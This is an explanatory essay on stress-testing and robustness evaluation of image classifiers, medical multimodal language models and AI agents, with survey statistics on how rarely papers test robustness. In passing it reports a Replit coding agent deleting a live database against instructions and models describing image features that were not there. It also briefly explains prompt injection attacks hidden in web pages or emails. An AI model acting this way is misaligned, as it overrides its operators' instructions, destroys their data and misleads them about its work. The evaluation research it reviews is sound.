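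Altering an input must not change the correct answer. A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but blurring an X-ray can erase a faint pneumonia, and enlarging it can push the affected part of the lung out of the frame. A radiologist should therefore reread a sample of the altered images without knowing the diagnosis. If the radiologist can't find the pneumonia, the team should weaken the alteration or drop it.

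The report should give the accuracy on each condition, an average and a worst case. If the hospital knows how common each condition is, the useful average is

$$\sum_c w_c A_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of images taken under condition *c* and $A_c$ is the accuracy on them. Suppose the X-ray classifier gets 95% of ordinary images right, 93% of tilted ones and 80% of dark ones, and that these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the hospital's images. The weighted average is then 94.0%. A plain average of the three would be 89.3%, which describes no real hospital.

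"Worst case" can mean the lowest accuracy on any condition, here 80%, or the share of images that the classifier gets right under every condition. The second figure could be from 68% to 80%, depending on how much the errors overlap between conditions, so readers can't work it out from the three accuracies.

### Corrupted images

ImageNet-C is the best-known stress test for photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from 15 types of corruption, such as noise, at five strengths each. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the corruption error for each type *c* as

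$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the network's share of wrong answers at strength *s*. Some corruptions are hard for every network, and dividing by AlexNet's errors puts all the types on a common scale. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet's own mCE is 100%.

A network can get a good mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

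$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Suppose blur raises AlexNet's error from 43% to an average of 80%, and a newer network's from 24% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, because it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on blurred images. But its relative error, which compares how much blur raises each network's error, is 36/37, or 97%, so blur does it almost as much damage as it did to AlexNet. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness to corruption hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

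The score is meaningful only if developers haven't trained the network on the 75 combinations of damage type and strength, because the test is meant to measure how the network handles unfamiliar damage.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial test needs a limit on what the attacker may change. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than 8. Another common limit restricts the total size of the change and lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. The accuracy under the strongest possible attack is

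$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right]$$

where *f* is the classifier, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct label, *δ* the change and *ε* the limit. An image counts as correct only if *no* permitted change makes the classifier get it wrong.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers use an attack, which searches for a harmful one. If the attack fails, there may be no harmful change, or the search may have been too weak. Measured accuracy is therefore at least as high as true accuracy under the permitted changes, and a weak attack can overstate it. Spratling tested a small CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images. The network classified 82% of ordinarily corrupted images correctly, but only 4% of images that an attack had altered within the limit of 8.

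Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the classifier's error fastest. A defence can make this gradient useless to the attack even though harmful changes still exist, an effect researchers call gradient masking. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. They measured lower accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

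Even a strong attack tests only the changes its limit allows. Talluri also describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging option, the models did worse than random guessing.

When a network is tested against several attacks, an image should count as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. If the network classifies 60% of images correctly under one attack and 58% under another, its accuracy against someone who can use both may be as low as 18%. How much this matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to tamper with the inputs. For most hospitals, dark images are probably a bigger problem than attackers.

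### Images that a classifier should reject

The X-ray classifier should reject an X-ray of a knee instead of classifying it. The usual method is to reject an image if the network's confidence in its top answer is below a threshold. Testers often set a different threshold for each set of unknown images. A hospital can't do this because it doesn't know in advance what kind of image will arrive.

Spratling's benchmark scores a classifier on five kinds of image: ordinary images, corrupted images, attacked images, images of objects from unknown categories, and unrecognisable patterns such as random pixels. It uses the same threshold for all five, set so that the classifier accepts 95% of the ordinary images it would label correctly. The classifier succeeds if it accepts an image and labels it correctly, or if it rejects an image it would have mislabelled. Rejection is always correct for the last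 two kinds.

The table shows results for some of the networks that Spratling took from near the top of the RobustBench leaderboards in November 2024. RobustBench ranks models only by their performance on attacked or corrupted images.

| Training images | Trained to resist | Ordinary | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown objects | Patterns | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 94.2% | 86.6% | 40.8% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
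| CIFAR-10 | Attacks with a total limit | 93.5% | 88.7% | 82.8% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacks with a limit per colour value | 92.0% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 59.3% | 21.2% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacks with a limit per colour value | 80.4% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 42.9% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet | Corruption | 85.8% | 74.7% | 32.1% | 46.5% | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet | Attacks with a limit per colour value | 79.8% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 99.0% | 76.2% |

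The CIFAR-100 network ranked first on its leaderboard for resisting attacks, but it confidently labelled about 94% of meaningless patterns, so someone could fool it without a sophisticated attack.

These percentages include credit for rejecting inputs the classifier would have misclassified, so they aren't ordinary accuracies. They also depend on the threshold. If the threshold is set so that a simple CIFAR-10 network accepts 99% rather than 95% of the ordinary images it gets right, its score on unknown objects falls from 75% to 39%.

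The mean is harder to defend because it gives random pixels the same weight as ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, a small, older kind of network trained with a method called PixMix got a mean of 64.6%, higher than any of the leaderboard models that Spratling tested, even though it scored only 11% on attacked images. A buyer should look at the five separate scores and ignore the mean.

### Equal accuracy and unequal robustness

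Two of the X-ray team's eight versions might be equally accurate even though one relies on the lungs and the other relies partly on the hospital's mark. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the cause underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and method don't determine which of many equally accurate networks training will produce, so the result depends on something as arbitrary as the random starting values.

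Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was more than 2 points. The sampling error with 50,000 images is at most 0.22 points, so most of the spread on pixelated images must reflect real differences between the copies.

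Jordan's experiments suggested that a training run that scores well on ordinary images by luck is hardly better than the others. But some runs really are better on pixelated images, so choosing among them is worthwhile. The X-ray team could therefore use a stress test to choose between versions with similar accuracy, as long as it measures the chosen version's robustness again on images not used to make the choice. It should also repeat the test after every retraining, since a retrained version with the same accuracy may have different weaknesses.

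### Medical questions without their images

Stress tests can also show how language models achieve high benchmark scores. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested leading models of 2025 on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with medical images. The questions came from two medical journals, *NEJM* (743) and *JAMA* (1,141).

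The five stress tests were:

- **Removing the images** from all the questions.
- **Removing the images from questions that need them**, a set of 175 from *NEJM* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text.
- **Reordering the answer options** in those 175 questions.
- **Replacing wrong options**, from one to all four, with irrelevant ones from other questions. In a variant, "Unknown" replaced one wrong option.
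- **Swapping the image** in 40 questions for one that made a previously wrong option correct.

The table gives accuracy before and after each change except the fourth. For the reordering, it shows results for the version without images. A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% on both journals even with the images.

| Model | *NEJM*, images removed | *JAMA*, images removed | 175 questions, images removed | Same 175 without images, options reordered | 40 questions, image swapped |
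|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 37.7 → 32.0 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 | 3.4 → 0.6 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

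Removing the images gives the clearest result. GPT-5 lost only 4 of its 87 points on *JAMA*, so that score is very little evidence that it can read the images. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks also judged the *JAMA* questions mostly answerable from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had the same *JAMA* score with images, but without them Gemini lost 10 points and o3 lost 2.

Guessing would get 20% of the 175 questions right. Without the images, GPT-5 got nearly 38% right, which is far too many to be luck. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is probably the best behaviour when the images are missing, but it gave the model the lowest score in the column, 3.4%.

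The fourth test helps explain why GPT-5 scored 38% without images. As irrelevant options replaced more of the wrong ones, its accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%. The original wrong options must have helped it guess, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training or because some diagnoses are more common than others. With the images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become easy to rule out.

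Gu and colleagues overstate some other results. They write that reordering the options lowered every model's accuracy when the images were left out, but o4-mini's didn't change. GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right, a fall of 5.7 points. If 40 of its answers had changed between right and wrong, the margin of error would be larger than that, at 7 points. With the images, GPT-5 got eight more questions right after the reordering. Asking the same questions twice in the original order would have shown how much of these changes was ordinary variation.

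The "Unknown" option raised GPT-5's accuracy without images by 5 points. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models use elimination and don't admit uncertainty. But a model that ignored "Unknown" and guessed at random would also gain 5 points, because it would be choosing among four options instead of five. The test also breaks the rule that the right answer must stay the same, because "Unknown" is arguably the best answer without the image, and the scoring counts it as wrong.

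The image swap caused the largest falls in the newer models, of 24 to 34 points, which are hard to attribute to chance even with only 40 questions. Gu and colleagues suggest that models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. Having clinicians answer both versions would have shown any difference in difficulty.

A sixth test, which doesn't count towards the robustness score, examined the models' explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually lowered accuracy, and some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image.

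The robustness score is the average of the first five tests. It's hard to interpret because a model loses marks in the first test if its accuracy falls without the images, and in the second if it does well without them. A model that never used the images would get full marks on the first test.

### Reworded instructions and injected faults

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied similar tests to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software such as a web browser. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 on 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 airline tasks, but they left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

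Another language model wrote five rewordings of each task, complete with typos and abbreviations. The score for robustness to wording is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on the rewordings}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}},\ 1\right)$$

When instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models' accuracy dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading an instruction does less damage in τ-bench's customer service tasks, where only a few actions are possible, than in GAIA's open-ended research tasks, where it can lead the agent to search for the wrong thing.

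The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a published rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. The ratio can also miss instability, because an agent that newly solved ten tasks and newly failed ten others would still score 1. Counting the tasks whose outcome changed would detect this.

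Most agents did very well when the researchers changed date formats, renamed data fields or made software calls fail. The failure test was milder than it sounds, though. It interfered with 20% of calls, but the published code then retries each of these up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that the agent ever sees the failure is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

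or about one call in 48. High scores on this test are weak evidence that agents cope with unreliable software.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent completes a task in 90% of independent runs, the probability that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Papers use two similar-looking names here. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. For an agent that succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the unbiased estimates are

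$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The first is in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), and the second is in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026). With nine successes in ten runs, the estimated chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 1, and the estimated chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7. Pass@*k* makes sense if a program can check every attempt and discard the failures. If each run issues a real refund, pass^*k* is the relevant measure, because a failed run can't be discarded.

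The 43% assumes a 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth also averages 90%, but it will succeed in all eight runs on 90% of tasks. For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty between tasks can only increase pass^*k*, so its minimum is that rate raised to the power *k*. Measured results are well above that minimum. The table includes figures from *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on training agents, and from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times.

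| Agent and benchmark | Average success | Runs | All succeed, if tasks were equally hard | All succeed, reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, τ²-bench | 90% | 3 | 73% | 82% | *GRADUS* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 70% | 3 | 35% | 61% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (Agent S3), OSWorld | 58% | 3 | 19% | 45% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, Thinkingbox | 58% | 20 | 0.002% | 47% | *One Success Isn't Reliability* |

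The 43% is therefore too pessimistic a forecast for a mixed set of tasks, and pass^*k* should not be calculated from an average. But the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is still large. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld at least once in ten runs, and about 36% in all ten.

A model's rank can also depend on whether the score measures average success, at least one success or success on every run. On Thinkingbox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by pass^20, the chance of solving a task in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 18%. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested models on 250 software security repairs, with four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra fixed 138 in all four attempts, compared with 132 for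 Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude fixed 198 at least once, compared with 182 for GPT-6 Astra. A team might therefore prefer Claude if it can test every fix, and GPT-6 Astra if it can't.

The Thinkingbox figures for pass^20 are slightly too high. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. The benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still scores 0.95²⁰, or 0.36.

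Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of inconsistency. Removing the randomness from how models choose words made two small models more reliable and a third less so. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what the scoring program would check helped more consistently. It raised pass^3 from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from vague instructions that an agent could reasonably read in a way the scoring program didn't accept. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

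Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails on each task. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months. The consistency scale is severe, since an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five on every task would score only 0.36. The finding also rests on just two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks.

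Establishing that an agent is reliable on a task takes many runs. Eight successes out of eight are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 69%. Showing that the rate is above 99% would take 299 successes in a row. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs start and keeping the measures separate. It also recommends reporting how severe the errors are, because an agent that fails one time in 50 by doing nothing is much safer than one that fails equally often by paying the wrong person.

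### Whether artificial tests predict performance in use

A stress test that uses artificial changes would be a poor guide for a buyer if a model might do badly on those changes and well on natural ones, or the reverse. Taori and colleagues found a weak link between the two in image recognition, which gives some support to this worry. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) measured what share of its ordinary ImageNet accuracy each model kept on each kind of image.

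CLIP-ViT-L-14, a large model trained on images with captions, kept 93.8% of its accuracy on images with natural changes, such as sketches and unusual views, but 67.6% on images with artificial ones, such as blur and noise. A network trained to resist attacks kept 38.8% on natural changes and 64.7% on artificial ones. Across the 16 models for which Feuer and colleagues list both figures, the rank correlation between the two works out at about 0.5. This shows some relationship, but it is too weak to choose a model by. No model kept 90% of its accuracy on the artificially changed images, but many of those images are hard even for people.

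Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests for agents could have given warning of real failures, though they didn't run the tests on the systems that failed. Their examples include a programming agent from Replit that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Testing whether the Replit agent still followed instructions when they were reworded might well have exposed the problem that led to the deletion, but it's easy to pick a suitable test once the failure is known. Better evidence would come from scoring many agents before release and then counting their failures in use.

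I think the objection is stronger against general robustness scores than against stress tests. If the X-ray classifier fails on images as dark as those the hospital produces, the hospital has found a fault, whatever the correlation across ImageNet models. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real images may differ in ways nobody thought to imitate. Some stress tests are useful even if they predict nothing. Removing the images from the *JAMA* questions showed that the benchmark hardly measures image reading, which would be true even if the models were excellent at it.

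The X-ray team can check its artificial changes against real ones. With 100 genuinely underexposed X-rays, it could measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 8 points, which is enough to notice if the artificial darkening had been much too mild.

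## How often papers test robustness, and why many do not

Most papers report only accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers in several fields have counted the papers that do more, but they counted different things, such as the use of test data from another source, confidence intervals or external validation, so nobody can combine their counts into a single rate.

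### Vision and language papers

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest count. It sampled 200 papers from three leading conferences: ACL (language, 2017 to 2021), CVPR (computer vision, 2019 to 2021) and MICCAI (medical imaging, 2021). All but five evaluated a model.

| | ACL | CVPR | MICCAI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that evaluated a model | 97 | 73 | 25 | 195 |
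| Used same-distribution test data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Used other test data | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Reported error bars | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Some papers used both sorts of test data. The 142 papers without other data make up 73% of the sample. None of the CVPR papers reported a significance test, although phrases such as "significantly better" were fairly common across the sample.

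Not all of the 53 papers that used other test data tested robustness. One team trained a model on texts about earthquakes and tested it on texts about floods, which tests the effect of a change in data. Others checked whether a model could predict the contents of a hand-made word list, which has little to do with robustness. The 27% figure also comes from a small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 34%. The researchers divided the papers among themselves, so they may not all have distinguished "same" from "other" data in the same way.

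We found no comparable count for general machine-learning papers from 2025 or 2026, but narrower recent reviews give little sign of a big improvement. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from academic publications between 2018 and 2024 and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of the benchmarks in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Measuring what Matters* may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

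*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed 231 experiments that used generative networks to detect or counter attacks. Researchers compared their method with another one in 207 of the experiments, but they reported repeated runs in only 16 and gave their random seeds in only 2.

### Agent safety benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 agent safety benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 by the risks each mainly measures. None was mainly about robustness and reliability, though seven covered them in part. By comparison, nine were mainly about the risks of several agents interacting, and seven were mainly about attacks on an agent's memory.

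That zero depends partly on how Li and colleagues define robustness. Their category covers invented facts that lead an agent to act wrongly, early mistakes that spread through later steps, and unsafe behaviour in one situation but not in an equivalent one. They put prompt injection in a separate category, which has five benchmarks. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and resisting them is arguably a kind of robustness too. They also left out benchmarks that measure only how well agents perform tasks, so tests like those of Rabanser and colleagues wouldn't count. The first author made the initial classification alone, and language models then flagged entries to recheck.

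Even so, safety benchmarks leave a gap because they normally present each dangerous situation in only one wording. A buyer needs to know whether an agent that refuses a harmful request will refuse it again when a customer phrases it differently.

### Intervals and claimed improvements in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, read all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in scans) from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Although 83.3% of the papers claimed to beat the best earlier methods, 54.8% gave no measure of variability, 21% gave a standard deviation, and only one paper gave confidence intervals.

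To see how much the missing intervals matter, the researchers reconstructed them for the 77 papers that gave enough information. They estimated each missing standard deviation from the method's average Dice score, using a curve fitted to the results of an earlier contest. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, while the typical lead over the second-best method was 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the second-best method's score fell inside the best method's interval. A paired comparison might still show a real difference between the two methods, so this doesn't prove that those leads were luck.

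A year later, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, took the pairing into account. It added 126 classification papers from the same conference and estimated the probability that each paper's top method was really no better than its runner-up. For a classifier, the estimate requires the two accuracies, the number of test images and the share of images that both methods got right. Papers don't usually report that share, so the researchers used a typical value from other models and tasks.

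The calculation is easy to follow in simplified form. Suppose a new method gets 90% of 500 images right, an old one gets 89%, and both are right on 85%. These are realistic figures, since the median test set in the classification papers had 500 images and the median lead was 1 point. Only the new method is right on 25 images, and only the old one on 20. If every true difference was equally plausible before the test (a "flat prior"), the plausible values afterwards follow a bell curve. Its centre is the measured lead of 1 point, and its standard deviation is the paired standard error, here 1.34 points. The part of the curve below zero is the probability that the claim is false:

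$$P(\text{false claim}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{1.34}\right) \approx 0.23$$

If the two methods were both right on 88% of the images instead of 85%, the probability would be 10%. With the original 85% overlap and 4,000 images, it would be 2%. Christodoulou and colleagues similarly conclude that showing a 1-point gain in accuracy requires a test set at least eight times the usual size.

They found a probability above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Segmentation papers had lower probabilities despite their smaller test sets (a median of 62 images), because a Dice score draws on every pixel and so contains more information than a single right or wrong answer. The results changed little when the researchers assumed more or less overlap between methods.

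The 86% is the share of claims with *more than a 5% chance* of being false, not the share that are false, and a paper with a 6% chance counts as much as one with 40%. The 5% and 30% thresholds still let us bound the expected share of false claims. With a flat prior, a method that is ahead can't have more than a 50% chance of being worse. So the expected share is at least 0.58 × 30% + 0.28 × 5%, or 19%, and at most 0.58 × 50% + 0.28 × 30% + 0.14 × 5%, or 38%. For segmentation, the same calculation gives 9% to 23%.

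These percentages also cover fewer papers than the totals suggest, because the estimate requires a reported accuracy and only 72% of the classification papers gave one. The estimate also accounts only for luck in the test images. Some authors may have picked the best of several versions or tuned their own method more carefully than the ones they compared it with, so the true share of false claims may well be higher.

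### External validation in medicine

Several reviews from 2026 count how many medical studies tested a model on outside data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues) covers kidney disease, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues) covers brain tumours. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues) covers devices that record signals such as heartbeat and brain waves. Pinto Neto and Pinho made a count for Parkinson's disease. Two smaller reviews cover tears in the body's main artery (*Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*) and rare diseases in children (*Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*).

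| Topic | Studies | With external validation | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (classifiers only) | 44 | 3 | 7% | Caragață and colleagues |
| Parkinson's disease | 264 | 20 | 8% | Pinto Neto and Pinho |
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 21 | 12% | Suleiman and colleagues |
| Aortic dissection | 40 | 7 | 18% | *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* |
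| Brain tumours | 213 | 40 | 19% | Brak and colleagues |
| Rare diseases in children | 81 | 21 | 26% | *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* |

Some of these external tests were weak. Five of the seven studies of aortic dissection tested on later patients from the same hospital, so only two studies (5%) tested a model elsewhere. Most of the 40 brain-tumour studies trained on one public dataset and tested on another, for instance on the next year's edition of the same contest dataset. Brak and colleagues found few tests on patients from several independent hospitals.

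The kidney count may miss some studies, because Suleiman and colleagues searched only one database, Scopus, and marked any detail missing from a paper as "not reported". They also couldn't identify an external test or a separate held-out set in 136 of the 169 studies. Many studies instead used cross-validation, in which each part of one dataset is used in turn as the test data.

The mental-health figure needs the most caution. Caragață and colleagues report that 3 of the 44 studies with a classifier (7%) used truly independent data, but elsewhere in the review they give the share as 23%. The 23% may refer to all 71 studies, but they don't explain the difference. They also give 15 out of 71 as 25%, when it is 21%. External validation was clearly uncommon, but the 7% isn't precise.

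Tests with deliberately altered inputs seem to be rarer still. Brak and colleagues searched 213 studies for any measured loss of performance from noise, lower resolution or a change of data source, and found none that they could extract. They acknowledge that their form may have missed informal checks. It probably did, because they describe one study in which the Dice score fell from 0.901 to 0.688 when one type of MRI scan was missing. This robustness test is useful for hospitals that don't always take every type of scan, but it didn't fit any of the form's three categories.

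### Why authors leave the tests out

People usually give four explanations for why many papers don't test robustness: reviewers reward top scores, new test data are expensive, researchers mainly want to compare learning methods, and a robustness test can only hurt a submission. All four are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

Authors behave as if reviewers want to see one method win. More than 80% of the MICCAI papers printed the best method's results in bold. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that reviewers value new models, tasks and metrics, which would leave less credit for testing an old model carefully. But published papers alone can't show what reviewers reward, because the rejected ones are missing.

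*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) analysed checklists from 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, including rejected papers. Authors stated whether they had reported the details others would need to repeat the work, and papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Careful teams may write better papers in other ways, and the checklist covered reproducibility rather than robustness. Still, the result weakens the argument that reviewers care only about the top score.

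Cost is a good explanation for the lack of tests at other hospitals. To measure its detection rate at one more hospital, the X-ray team would need over a thousand new images and radiologists to diagnose them. Brain-tumour researchers mostly avoided this expense. About half of their studies used free datasets from Kaggle or the BraTS contest, and only 18.8% used an institution's own data. But cost can't explain why so few of them tried a second free dataset or added noise to scans they already had. Nor can it explain missing confidence intervals, which Christodoulou and colleagues could reconstruct from a few published numbers.

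The third explanation, that researchers mainly want to compare learning methods, has the best theoretical support. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a *learner*, meaning a training method, and evaluating an *application*. They compare "Is this a good model?" to "Is this a good glass?", where the answer depends on whether the glass is for a toddler's drink or for serving wine to one's boss. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods learns more from the same photographs can reasonably test both on more photographs from the same source. But a hospital would need further assumptions to predict performance on its own patients from that result.

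Hutchinson and colleagues identify six such assumptions, two of which bear directly on robustness. One is that the test data resemble the data the model will be used on. The other, which they call "input myopia", is that evaluators need only check whether each answer was right, without considering the input. An evaluator who does this can't notice that the errors are mostly on dark X-rays, or that two nearly identical images got different answers.

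This explanation works for the choice of test data but not for the missing statistics. Someone who wants to know which method learns better especially needs repeated runs and a paired test, because the result is a difference between two scores. In Hutchinson and colleagues' sample, 16% of papers reported statistical significance and 13% reported error bars. The explanation also fits poorly in medicine, where authors often present a model as a way to diagnose patients.

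The fourth explanation is that authors have little incentive to report robustness tests. If a paper already reports 95% accuracy, a good result on blurred images adds little, while a bad one gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. This explanation holds only if reviewers don't mind when the test is missing. If they treated its absence as a bad sign, authors with good results would want to publish them. The explanation also doesn't apply to papers whose main claim is that a method is robust, because they need the test to support that claim.

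The evidence on this is thin. Brain-tumour studies with external validation had an average Dice score of 0.905, compared with 0.887 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. The externally validated studies didn't score visibly worse, perhaps because their teams were better or because teams with bad external results left them out. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which tests researchers ran but didn't publish, for example from plans they registered in advance.

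I suspect that habit explains much of why papers omit confidence intervals. Even Christodoulou and colleagues, who specialize in evaluation, admit that their own earlier papers often failed to meet the standards they recommend. An author who has read a hundred results tables without intervals will probably leave them out too, without meaning to hide anything.

### The case for a shared simple test

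A single accuracy on a shared dataset is useful partly because any team can calculate it in an afternoon and compare it with hundreds of earlier results. Recht and colleagues also found that, on ordinary photographs, models that differ widely in accuracy mostly keep their ranking on new images. A paper about a faster way to train networks may not need to include tests on hospital data or images with fog.

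If authors all choose their own robustness tests, their results might be impossible to compare. This has happened in research on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, for example to detect when the model is likely to be wrong. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveyed papers on how probes perform on data unlike their training data. No two papers used the same combination of datasets, so a reader can't tell from their results which probe is the most robust. Of these papers, 54% covered only one type of change from the training data, and many of the favourable results came from artificial data.

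It's also efficient for specialists to do this work. Anyone can use Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted photographs, and the results of Taori and colleagues' single study are much easier to compare than results from 204 separate papers would have been.

This division of labour works less well for lesser-known models, because specialists mostly test well-known ones. If the developers of the kidney classifier in one of Suleiman and colleagues' 169 studies don't test it elsewhere, probably nobody will. Robustness also gets little space in the literature on how to evaluate AI. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) grouped 730 items from evaluation papers by theme. Sixteen (2%) were about robustness and stress testing, compared with 87 about how to design tests and tasks.

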